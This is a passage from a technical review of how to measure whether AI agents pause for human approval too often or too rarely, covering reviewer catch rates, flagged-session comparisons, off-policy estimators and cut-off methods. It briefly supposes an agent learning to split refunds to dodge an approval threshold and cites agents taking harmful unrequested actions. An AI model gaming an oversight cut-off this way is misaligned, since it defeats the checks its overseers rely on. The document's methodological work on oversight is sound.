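Small errors in the inputs also have large effects. The correction divides by the gap between the catch rate and the wrong-refusal rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when this gap is small. In version A of the worked example, the catch rate is 12.5 percent and the wrong-refusal rate is 2.6 percent (25 of 960), so the correction gives the true harmful share of 4 percent. An evaluator who put the wrong-refusal rate at 2 percent would get 9.5 percent instead. Measuring that rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 11,000 test prompts known to be harmless.

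The problem gets worse as harm becomes rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when rule-breaking content is rare on a platform, false alarms account for most of the error in measuring it. Likewise, if one paused action in 1,000 is harmful and users refuse 2 percent of the harmless ones, almost every refusal is a mistake, and doubling the number of harmful actions would hardly change the refusal rate.

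### Catch rates from other studies

Borrowing the missing figure from another study doesn't work either, because refusal rates differ between studies. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45 percent of the unsafe proposals and 8.3 percent of the harmless ones. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. They refused 59.6 percent of the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task and 5.9 percent of the 11 that the task required.

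These catch rates are three to four times as high as the one in Anthropic's study. But if Claude Code users refused harmless actions as often as either group did, they would refuse more than 3 percent of requests even if none were harmful. With the volunteers' figures from Hossain and colleagues, the formula gives a harmful share of about minus 14 percent, which is impossible. People in a study about approving actions evidently refuse more readily than people trying to get their work done.

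Yan's figure also counts approvals of actions that go beyond the task as misses, even though such actions can be harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Some of the approvals counted as misses were probably sensible choices by people who liked the suggestion.

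Another likely reason for the gap is that bad actions were common in both studies, making up half of the proposals in one and seven of 18 in the other. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a session that might include dozens of prompts. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did.

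*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that users of agents seldom get.

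Searching an image differs from reading a command, so the numbers from image searches should not be applied to approval prompts. But if the pattern does hold for approval prompts, an agent that starts to pause before safer actions makes harmful ones rarer among its requests, and its reviewers then miss a larger share of them. An excess pause would cost more than the $5 review, because it would weaken the reviews of the other pauses. The correction formula would also need a catch rate measured with harmful actions as rare as they are in real use, because a test in which half the actions are harmful would give too high a rate.

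### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a business's live database. At that level or above, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

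Unlike the planted commands, these actions had real consequences. But the users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice do their most dangerous work in manual mode, so more of the work there will go badly wrong even if they review it well. Other differences could favor either mode. For example, auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives each session more chances to go wrong.

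The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Out of every 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would then be flagged and involve serious unrequested harm. The ranking reverses if Anthropic flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Neither percentage includes harm in unflagged sessions.

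The grader can make mistakes too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and compared its automatic quality checks with a full review by people. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic verdict flagged none, while people confirmed 23 separate defects. Much of this was due to a fault in the setup, where nothing connected the grading model's notes to the verdict. In a set of 220 conversations, the model had noted a suspected bug in 57 percent. The grader was weakest on faults that can be found only by comparing several turns of a conversation. Deciding whether a user asked for a deletion requires that kind of comparison, because the request may have come an hour before the command.

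If Anthropic's grader missed the same share of harm in both modes, both percentages are too low, though the ratio between them is right. But it may have missed a larger share in manual sessions, where the user's approval appears next to every action and a grader could mistake it for an explicit request. Manual review would then look safer than it was, and the true gap would be wider than reported.

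The comparison therefore adds some support to the planted-command study, whose results point in the same direction and do not depend on which mode users chose. The comparison cannot show how much harm switching from one mode to the other would prevent. It also cannot show whether auto mode blocks too much, because it counts harm but not the work that mistaken blocks delayed.

### Stops and interruptions

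Users can interrupt an agent when it goes too far, but a low rate of interruptions does not by itself show that the agent pauses often enough, because the rate varies with users' experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the share of Claude Code turns that users interrupted, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users.

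As users gained experience, the interruption rate rose because they stopped approving each step in advance and stepped in later instead, not because the agent became worse. A user who is away while the agent works won't interrupt it, even if it behaves badly.

Most interruptions would not count as missed pauses. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have come just before or after a harmful action, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest.

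The agent also stops for a mix of reasons. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11 percent, so escalation in the sense used here is a small part of the total. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that asked twice as many pointless questions on hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

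To turn either count into an error rate, an evaluator would have to know whether each stop was worth making and whether a stop would have been worthwhile during each stretch of uninterrupted work. A count is more informative alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because people had stopped paying attention, although Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

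## Off-policy evaluation from an agent's own logs

Approval rates and interruption counts describe how people responded to the pauses an agent made. To decide whether it should pause more or less often, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened under a different rule for when to pause. Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate this from existing records, without trying out the new rule.

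The logging policy is the rule the agent followed for pausing or running while it produced the log. The target policy is the rule the evaluator wants to assess. A policy can involve chance. For example, a language model might pause with a probability of 95 percent in a certain situation.

The methods require two conditions, which *Time After Time* (Wald, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) sets out for decisions about when to treat a patient. Overlap means that the logging policy had some chance of making every choice the target policy might make. Ignorability means, roughly, that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice and its result. An agent's log can meet ignorability more easily than a hospital's records can. Overlap is the harder condition for an agent, because many agents follow a fixed rule with no randomness.

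### Three estimators

Let n be the number of actions in the log. For each action, x is everything the agent knew when it decided, a is its choice (run or pause), and y is the loss that followed. The logging policy made that choice with probability p(a|x), and the target policy would have made it with probability q(a|x).

Inverse propensity weighting estimates the average loss under the target policy as

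(1/n) × Σ [q(a|x) ÷ p(a|x)] × y,

where Σ means adding up over all n actions. The ratio q(a|x) ÷ p(a|x) is the action's weight. A choice that the agent made rarely, but that the target policy would always make, gets a large weight because it has to stand in for the similar cases in which the agent chose differently.

In version B of the worked example, a pause ends the action. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 paused actions had a 5 percent chance of running anyway, and that 50 ran and 2 of those did harm. The evaluator wants to estimate how many of the 1,000 would have done harm under a target policy that never pauses. Each of the 50 would have run for certain under that policy, so its weight is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The other 950 get a weight of zero because the target policy would not have paused them. The two harmful actions count 20 times each, which gives an estimate of 40, the true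 number.

The estimate will be less accurate in some months. If 40 of the 1,000 actions are harmful and each has a 5 percent chance of running, none of the 40 will run in about one month out of eight, and the estimate for that month will be zero. In about one month out of seven, at least four will run, and the estimate will be 80 or more. A common variant, self-normalized weighting, removes some of this noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If 60 actions happened to run and 3 of them did harm, plain weighting would give an estimate of 60 harmful actions, and self-normalized weighting would give 50.

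An outcome model avoids weights altogether. The evaluator trains a model on actions whose results are known and uses it to predict the results of the target policy's choices:

(1/n) × Σ m(x, t),

where t is the choice the target policy would make in situation x, and m(x, t) is the predicted loss after that choice. The predictions are steady from month to month, but they can be badly wrong for paused actions. Suppose the agent runs a deletion when the branch's contents already exist in the main code and pauses when they don't. A model trained on the deletions that ran will find that deleting branches is nearly always harmless, and it will apply that lesson to branches that hold the only copy of someone's work. A longer log of the same kind would make the model more confident without making it more accurate. In version B, a model that learned only the average risk of the actions that ran would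 arrive at the same 5 harmful actions, instead of 40, as the simple extrapolation did.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct it:

(1/n) × Σ { m(x, t) + [q(a|x) ÷ p(a|x)] × (y − m(x, a)) }.

The last bracket is the model's error on an action whose result is known. The model predicted 0.25 harmful actions among the 50 that ran, but there were 2, so its prediction was 1.75 too low. Each action had a 5 percent chance of running, so this error is multiplied by 20. That gives a correction of 35, which raises the model's estimate from 5 to 40.

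The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is usually small because it depends on the product of the two errors. But adding an outcome model doesn't reduce the noise much when harm is rare. In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 28 harmful actions with weighting alone. An outcome model that gave the exact risk of every action would lower it only to about 26, because chance still determines whether an action with a known risk of 14 percent does harm.

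### Laxer and stricter rules

Without the random exceptions, the 1,000 paused actions in version B had no chance of running. Their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and no action in the log can represent them. An evaluator who overlooks this may still get a plausible number. Plain weighting adds up the losses of only the actions that ran, so it would estimate that an agent that never paused would cause 45 harms a month, when the true figure is 85. Since 45 harms also occurred with the pauses in place, the estimate would suggest that the pauses prevented nothing. Self-normalized weighting and the simple outcome model would both give 50, because they assume that the paused actions resembled the ones that ran.

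Nothing in a log of this kind can reveal excess pauses, however long the log is or however the evaluator reweights it.

A stricter rule is easier to assess, because the log records what happened when the actions it would pause ran. Say an engineer proposes to pause every deletion of a branch that somebody changed in the past week, and this covers the 200 actions that ran at 11.5 percent risk. In the log, 23 of them were harmful and cost $11,500 in total. Reviewing all 200 would have cost $1,000. Ignoring wrong refusals, the new rule would have saved money if the reviewer refused more than about 8.7 percent of the harmful actions (1,000 ÷ 11,500). Even the 13.6 percent refusal rate of the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study would have been enough.

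The catch rate has to come from another source, because no reviewer looked at these actions. The calculation also works only if harms come to light before the evaluator counts them. A colleague on leave may not notice for a month that her branch is missing, and if only 10 of the 23 harms had come to light, the reviewer would seem to need a catch rate of 20 percent. The evaluator should also test the rule on a different month from the one that inspired it, because one can always find a rule that would have stopped last month's accidents.

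A team that relies on such logs will therefore probably make its agent stricter over time.

Version A is less one-sided because its log contains direct evidence of what would have happened under a laxer rule for the 970 approved actions, though not for the 30 refused ones.

### Classifiers that decline to answer

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) covers the same problem for abstaining classifiers, which are models that may decline to label an input. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas asked how accurate such a model would be if it had to answer every time, and treated the withheld answers as missing data. Ignorability holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the model cannot see the correct answer when it decides whether to abstain. Overlap holds only if the model abstains partly at random, so that it has at least a small chance of answering on every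 input. Otherwise, nobody could tell how badly the model would do on the inputs it always declines.

One simulation compared two classifiers that tended to abstain where mistakes were likely. On the inputs they answered, they were right 86 and 81 percent of the time. Had they answered every input, they would have been right 86 and 74 percent of the time. Measuring accuracy only on the answered inputs therefore captured less than half of the real difference between them.

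The researchers then tried the three estimators on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 inputs each and counted how often a 95 percent confidence interval missed the true difference. A valid interval should miss it 5 percent of the time. With two flexible machine-learning methods, the outcome model's intervals missed it 64 and 91 percent of the time, those from inverse propensity weighting 14 and 3 percent, and the doubly robust ones 5 percent with both methods. The doubly robust intervals were also about half as wide as those from weighting. With simple linear methods, which could not describe either the abstentions or the accuracy correctly, the doubly robust intervals missed the true difference every time.

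They also tested two image classifiers that abstained by a fixed threshold, which breaks the overlap condition. The doubly robust interval still contained the true value, but the researchers explain that this was because the classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and were about equally good on the ones they declined. An evaluator who could not see the withheld answers could not have known this.

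Palomba and colleagues object that random abstention is "impractical" for systems that defer to people. Such systems usually give each case a score and defer everything above a threshold, an approach earlier work had shown to be optimal. A strict threshold leaves no overlap in scores between deferred and non-deferred cases, so their estimates for such systems cover only cases close to the threshold.

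Choe and colleagues accept that their condition conflicts with how companies deploy these systems, and propose regulation to resolve this. Companies would have to give auditors a version of the system that reveals the withheld answer in at least an agreed share of cases. Choe and colleagues worry that companies could otherwise use abstention to avoid blame. As an example, they cite an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, which found that in 16 incidents Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

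The proposal suits classifiers better than agents, because the outcome of an agent's paused action is unknown unless somebody lets it run. For agents, the objection is therefore about more than convenience, and deliberately releasing paused actions at random needs its own justification. But the objection applies only to randomness that somebody has to add, and a language model's choices often vary already.

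### Chance in the model's own choices

A language model usually produces text by drawing each word or word fragment at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same request can lead an agent to different actions. *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on this variation, uses the example of a support agent that can look up a customer, check whether a refund is due, issue a credit or escalate to a person. *STALE* (2026) lists other sources of variation that remain when the prompt is fixed, such as how a server groups requests into batches and differences between the servers that host a model.

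If an agent sometimes runs an action that it would usually pause, its log contains some unplanned overlap. To use it, an evaluator needs to know how likely the agent was to run each action. The evaluator can estimate this by giving the model the same logged context again, say 20 times, and counting how often it pauses. Each rerun stops at the decision, so no action is carried out. If the model pauses 19 times and runs the action once, the estimated probability of running is 5 percent, and the logged run gets a weight of 20.

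This use of reruns is an inference from related research, not an established way to evaluate escalation. The closest support is *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021), which showed that an algorithm's decisions can serve as a natural experiment if the analyst knows the algorithm and can simulate it. The algorithm's decisions depend only on its recorded inputs and chance, and the chance part is unrelated to the outcome. *Research Design Meets Market Design* applies similar reasoning to school places, where the comparison uses all and only the applicants whose probability of getting a place was strictly between 0 and 1.

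For an agent, the weights are valid only under three conditions. First, the context must be complete, including hidden instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and anything the agent had stored in memory. Second, the model and its settings must be unchanged. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that thresholds for escalating differ greatly between models, so rerunning old cases on a newer model would give the wrong probabilities. Third, the model's choice between pausing and proceeding must vary on the cases in question.

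The last condition often fails. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reran 50 cases in which an agent had to sort compliance alerts. A Qwen model made the same decision every time in all 50 cases, GPT-OSS in 43 and Claude Sonnet in 41. An evaluator could therefore use at most 9 of the 50 cases for any model, and those are likely to be borderline. Reruns can help to assess pauses that the agent makes only some of the time, but not those it always makes.

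Twenty reruns are also too few. If the agent's true chance of going ahead without a pause is 5 percent, all 20 will end in a pause more than a third of the time, and the estimated weight will be infinite. If one of the 20 goes ahead, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability is about 0.1 to 25 percent, so the weight could be between 4 and nearly 800. With 400 reruns, of which 20 go ahead, the range for the weight narrows to roughly 14 to 35. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives a formula for the worst-case error of such estimates, with the caveat that it fails if one run can affect the next, for instance by changing a shared database.

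Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried computing the probability directly for chatbot answers, by adding up the model's own probabilities for each piece of the logged text, and found this unreliable. When they compared a model with an exact copy of itself, every weight should have been 1, but the weights varied so much that the log was only as informative as one 26 percent of its size. They think weighting may still work where a system chooses from a short list, such as which tool to call. The decision to run or pause is such a choice, as long as the evaluator counts the decisions and ignores differences in wording.

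Another option is to estimate the probabilities by fitting a statistical model to the log. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with 280 rated replies to seven users from an AI health coach that could search the web, run code or send email. Their fitted probabilities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size can turn a true probability of 5 percent into 21 percent, which reduces the weight from 20 to about 5. A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated value, 0.30, but its confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.52 and overlapped the interval for never using one. The same policy seemed to do worse than using no tools for people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities.

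The best solution is to record the probabilities when the agent makes its decisions. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* that inverse propensity weighting is unbiased when the probabilities are known, however complicated the agent's rule is. If they are unknown, no method can guarantee a good estimate without further assumptions, even when the log contains every factor that influenced the decision. The researchers note that companies generally do not record how their algorithms assign people to treatments, and recommend that companies start doing so.

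### Long tasks

So far, this section has treated each action as a separate decision. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions in a row, and an evaluator has to multiply the weights of those decisions to evaluate the whole task. If the target policy would make three choices that the agent made with a probability of 5 percent each, the weight is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. About one task in 8,000 takes that path, so a log of 10,000 tasks would contain about one example. The estimate would depend almost entirely on how that task turned out.

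Landesberg and Narayan describe a common check for this problem, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

In a log of 1,000 tasks, if one task has a weight of 8,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.3. A low value is a clear warning, but a high one can be misleading. In the worked example with the 5 percent chance of running, 9,000 actions have a weight of 1 and 50 have a weight of 20, so the effective sample size is about 3,400, but everything the evaluator knows about the paused actions comes from those 50. In the chatbot study, adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1 percent of the log to over 80 percent. The estimates still ranked the better of two systems first only 47 percent of the time, no better than chance, because the log included too few answers of the kind that the other systems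 would give.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found in a benchmark with 540 test conditions that how far the two policies disagree matters most. A low effective sample size was only moderately associated with larger errors (a rank correlation of −0.41).

Language models make the problem worse if the evaluator treats every word as a choice, because the probability of any particular long answer is close to zero (*OTROPE*, 2026). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports weights for whole tasks that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers took agents for tasks such as online shopping and household chores, made them worse by mixing in random actions, and checked whether each estimator ranked the resulting versions correctly. A correlation of 1 would mean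 a perfect ranking. Inverse propensity weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to put the worse versions first, while the doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15 and the outcome model −0.07. The researchers' own method, which learns a simulator of the environment from the log, averaged 0.82. But most of these rankings involved only five versions of an agent, and a simulator trained on logs has no information about actions that never ran.

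Wald and colleagues describe fitted Q-evaluation, another way to avoid multiplying weights. It works backwards from the end of a task, training a model at each step to predict the eventual loss if the target policy makes all later choices. It is still an outcome model, so it has the same trouble with actions that the agent always paused. Combining it with weights in a doubly robust estimate does not always help. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used hospital records to evaluate language models that recommend sepsis treatment. After one stage of training, the doubly robust estimate became unstable and fell outside the range of values that patients' outcomes could produce.

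An evaluator can keep the weights manageable by testing a smaller change in policy. Only choices on which the two policies differ change the weight, so a target policy that drops a single pause and otherwise behaves like the logged agent has a weight of 20, not 8,000. Ozolcer and Bae similarly judged each reply by itself and made no claim about whole conversations. But such an estimate can miss later consequences, for example if an agent that gets away with one careless deletion goes on to make ten more.

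### A year of payments at Adyen

The methods can work well when the conditions are right. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes their use at a company that processes card payments for shops. Adyen's software can make a customer's bank more likely to accept a payment request by adjusting the request, for instance by changing some of the data sent with it. Engineers normally compare two versions of the software in an A/B test, which gives each version part of the live traffic. But 58 percent of these tests showed no clear difference, which wasted more than 20 weeks a year.

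Adyen's software usually picks the adjustment it rates best, which would leave no overlap. But on a small part of the traffic it picks at random, with known probabilities, in order to learn. Egg used this traffic to estimate the results of new versions and compared the estimates with a year of completed A/B tests.

Inverse propensity weighting and its self-normalized variant both had correlations above 0.8 with the A/B results in every week. The outcome model's correlation was negative, and the doubly robust estimator's was close to zero. Egg suspects that the outcome model described the banks' behavior badly and made the doubly robust estimates worse too. That explains the result only partly, because a bad outcome model should add noise but not bias to the doubly robust estimate when the probabilities are known. The noise in plain weighting mostly disappeared after about a million transactions.

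A correlation above 0.8 means the estimates rose and fell with the real results, which helps in choosing between versions but does not prove that the estimates were the right size. Adyen uses the estimates to decide which versions to A/B test. Egg argues that wrongly rejecting a good version is the worse mistake, because the A/B test will catch a bad version that gets through, but nobody will look again at a rejected good one.

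Off-policy evaluation is much easier for payments than for an agent's pauses because declined payments are common, the company learns of them quickly, and a bad random choice costs little. In the worked example, harm is rare and each instance costs $500. If an action has a 5 percent chance of running, reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the estimate would take nearly four years of logs. An agent used by millions of people could collect that much data in days, but a company with one agent in its billing department could not.

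### Bias, cost and exposure

Besides known probabilities and good overlap, the estimators require that one action's outcome not depend on what happened to the others. An agent's actions can break this assumption. If two paused commands would each delete the same branch, running either one does the damage, so scoring both as harmful counts the same loss twice. An evaluator can reduce this error by treating each group of related actions as one decision.

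The calculations take little compute. Inverse propensity weighting needs weights only for the actions that did harm, because harmless ones add zero to the total. In the example with random exceptions, 47 harmful actions ran, so rerunning each one 400 times would take 18,800 calls to the model. Keeping the old model available and storing complete contexts is a larger burden. Those contexts may contain customers' messages, passwords and source code that a company would otherwise delete.

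Off-policy evaluation exposes nobody to new harm because it uses only actions that have already run and reruns that stop before any action takes effect. This is its main advantage over methods that deliberately release paused actions. The advantage disappears if a developer could make the agent pause reliably before dangerous actions but keeps its decisions to pause partly random to get better data. The people harmed by those actions are then subjects in an experiment, even if the evaluator only reads the logs.

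## Estimates from differences between reviewers, cut-offs and bounds

Off-policy evaluation doesn't work for a kind of action that the agent always pauses before, but similar actions may still be treated differently for other reasons. If several reviewers share the agent's requests, some will approve actions that others would refuse. If the agent pauses above a fixed risk score, the actions just below the cut-off resemble those just above it. Where neither applies, an evaluator can still calculate the best and worst that the missing outcomes could have been. None of these methods requires releasing an action that would otherwise have stayed paused, but getting more than a range from best to worst requires assumptions about the missing outcomes.

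### Reviewers of differing leniency

The idea comes from research on courts. If a court assigns cases without regard to defendants' risk, strict and lenient judges see similar people, and the lenient judges release some whom the strict ones would have jailed. Contraction, the method Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses these differences to test whether a risk score would choose better than judges.

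For example, in New York City's bail records for 2008 to 2013, the most lenient fifth of judges released 829 of every 1,000 defendants, and the next fifth released 763. The evaluator starts with the 829, whose outcomes are all known, and ranks them by an algorithm's risk score. The evaluator then removes the riskiest 66, as if a judge had jailed them, leaving 763. Finally, the evaluator counts how many of the 763 missed a hearing and divides by the original 1,000 to compare the result with that of the stricter judges.

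Those stricter judges jailed 66 more people per 1,000 than the most lenient group, and had 9.9 percent fewer missed hearings. Jailing the 66 whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest would have cut missed hearings by 20.1 percent. Jailing 28 of them would have matched the judges' 9.9 percent reduction.

Contraction can only assess rules stricter than the most lenient judges, because nobody knows what the 171 people those judges jailed would have done if released. It can also make the algorithm look better than it is. If lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger from things nobody records, such as a defendant's manner, the algorithm would start with a group they had already screened for those signs. There is little sign of this in New York, where a model fitted to the people released by lenient judges also predicted quite accurately how those released by stricter judges behaved.

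Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, needed to estimate what share of all defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again (misconduct) if everyone were released, which contraction cannot provide. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, explain their approach with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the misconduct rate among those released is almost the same as the rate for all defendants. No such judge existed, so they plotted each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a curve, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. With 268 judges and 595,186 cases, the method gave 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. The average release rate was 73 percent, so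 the curve had to extend some way beyond most of the data.

Approval requests need a much shorter extension, because reviewers approve nearly all of them. Suppose the company in version A of the worked example sends each request to one of three reviewers at random, and after a year has records of 12,000 paused actions.

| Reviewer | Requests | Refused | Approved | Approved actions that did harm | Harm rate among approved actions |
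|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4,000 | 60 | 3,940 | 150 | 3.81% |
| Middling | 4,000 | 120 | 3,880 | 140 | 3.61% |
| Strict | 4,000 | 180 | 3,820 | 130 | 3.40% |

A straight line through the three harm rates reaches 4.0 percent at zero refusals, which is the true share of actions that are harmful. That implies 480 harmful actions in the year, of which the reviewers stopped 60 and 420 got through. The reviews cost $60,000, so the reviewers would have to stop 120 harmful actions for the reviews to pay for themselves, and they seem to have stopped far fewer. But chance alone could shift the estimate of 60 by about 100 in either direction, so a year of records from one team is not enough to tell whether the reviews pay for themselves.

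The line may also bend where there are no data. If even lenient reviewers refuse the most blatant cases, the last 60 refused cases could be far more dangerous than the trend suggests.

Contraction uses the same records to test whether a risk score would refuse the right actions. The evaluator takes the lenient reviewer's 3,940 approvals and removes the 120 with the highest scores, which raises the number of refusals to the strict reviewer's 180. If the 120 come from the band with a 14 percent risk, about 17 of them were harmful, which leaves 133 harmful actions among the approvals. The strict reviewer approved 130 harmful actions, so there is no evidence that the score would do better than she does.

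### When leniency is a poor guide

A reviewer who is lenient overall may be strict about some things. Stevenson (2016) studied 331,615 criminal cases in Philadelphia, where only eight magistrates set bail. Stevenson's preferred analysis let each magistrate's leniency vary over time and with the offense and the defendant's criminal history and race. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's requests who used to work in customer support might readily approve refunds but refuse most deletions. Her overall refusal rate would look average, so neither habit would show up in it.

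How much this matters depends on the method. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a "heuristic" and treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by influencing the decision. Many such analyses also assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, which is untrue if the lenient judge is stricter about some offenses. Arnold and colleagues do not need that assumption, but they do assume that the curve keeps its shape up to a release rate of 100 percent. A company could fit a separate line for each type of action, but each line would then be based on fewer records.

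The reviewer must also affect the outcome only by approving or refusing. Stevenson argues that this holds for Philadelphia's bail magistrates, because the rest of the bail hearing is a formality and the magistrates' schedules are unrelated to those of the judges and attorneys who influence the case later. A reviewer who approves a deletion, watches it run and restores a lost branch breaks this condition, so her approvals look safer than the same approvals from another reviewer.

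For coding agents, the main obstacle is that the person who answers a request is usually the one who gave the agent its task, so requests are not randomly assigned to reviewers. The method is much better suited to shared queues, such as those of a refunds department.

Version B has no reviewers, but an evaluator might be able to use differences between agents instead. If a company already sends tasks at random to two models and one of them pauses less, that model's actions can be used in the same way as the lenient judge's releases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's measurements suggest that models differ enough for this. The evaluator would have to compare whole tasks, though, because the two models may propose different actions as well as pause at different points.

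### Actions close to a cut-off

Suppose a customer-service agent can grant refunds of up to $100 by itself and has to ask about larger ones. A refund of $99 and a refund of $101 probably carry about the same risk of fraud, but the agent pauses only for the larger one. Regression discontinuity is a method that compares cases on either side of such a cut-off. The effect of pausing is

average loss just above the cut-off − average loss just below it,

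and a negative result means that pausing saves money there. The method works without overlap, but it needs continuity. The average loss from running an action, and the average loss from pausing it, must not jump at the cut-off for some other reason. If refunds above $100 also triggered a fraud check by the bank, for example, the difference would mix the effect of the pause with the effect of the check.

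Palomba and colleagues used this method for situations where the model's answers to the deferred cases are missing, much like an agent's hidden outcomes. They tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, covering everyday photographs, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays.

In the synthetic data, when the system deferred 80 percent of cases, people were about 36 percentage points less accurate than the model at the cut-off, so it was deferring too much. When it deferred 40 percent, people were about 49 points more accurate there, so it was deferring too little. At 50 to 60 percent, the difference in accuracy there was indistinguishable from zero, and the human and the model together were most accurate.

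On the real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Palomba and colleagues suggest that their test sets were too small and that people and models were often about equally good near the cut-off. One exception was a hate-speech system that deferred 10 percent of posts. At its cut-off, people were about 35 percentage points more accurate than the model.

For an agent, the comparison can be made in dollars. Suppose an agent in version A scores its actions accurately and pauses when the risk of harm is above 2 percent. Just below the cut-off, the average loss is $10 (2 percent of $500). Just above it, a perfect reviewer stops every harmful action, so the only loss is the $5 review. Pausing saves $5 at the cut-off, so the agent pauses too rarely. If the reviewer catches only 12.5 percent of harmful actions, the loss just above the cut-off is $5 for the review plus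 $8.75 for the harm that gets through. Pausing then costs $3.75 more than running, so the agent pauses too often.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the catch rate or the outcomes of refused actions for this, because the calculation uses only losses that occurred. If wrong refusals delay useful work, the loss from that delay counts as part of the loss above the cut-off. In version B, the harm rate just below the cut-off also provides an estimate of what the actions just above it would have done, which no reweighting of that log could provide.

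This method needs many actions near the cut-off, because rare $500 losses make the average loss vary a lot from sample to sample. It would take about 4,900 actions just below a 2 percent cut-off to bring the standard error of their average loss down to $1.

The estimate also applies only to pauses near the cut-off. In the worked example, the least risky paused actions have a 0.6 percent risk of harm, and a comparison at the cut-off would correctly show that pausing for them loses money. An evaluator who applied this result to all 1,000 pauses would also scrap the 500 riskier ones, which are worth $16,000 a month with a perfect reviewer. The comparison would not reveal the 200 missed pauses either, because the agent gave those actions the same low score as thousands of safe ones.

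People may also learn the cut-off. A customer who knows about the $100 limit can ask for two refunds of $60, and an agent trained to finish quickly might learn to split refunds too. The refunds just under the limit would then include more fraud than those just above it, which breaks continuity. Unusually many refunds between $95 and $100 would be a warning sign. As Palomba and colleagues point out, data can show that continuity fails but can't prove that it holds.

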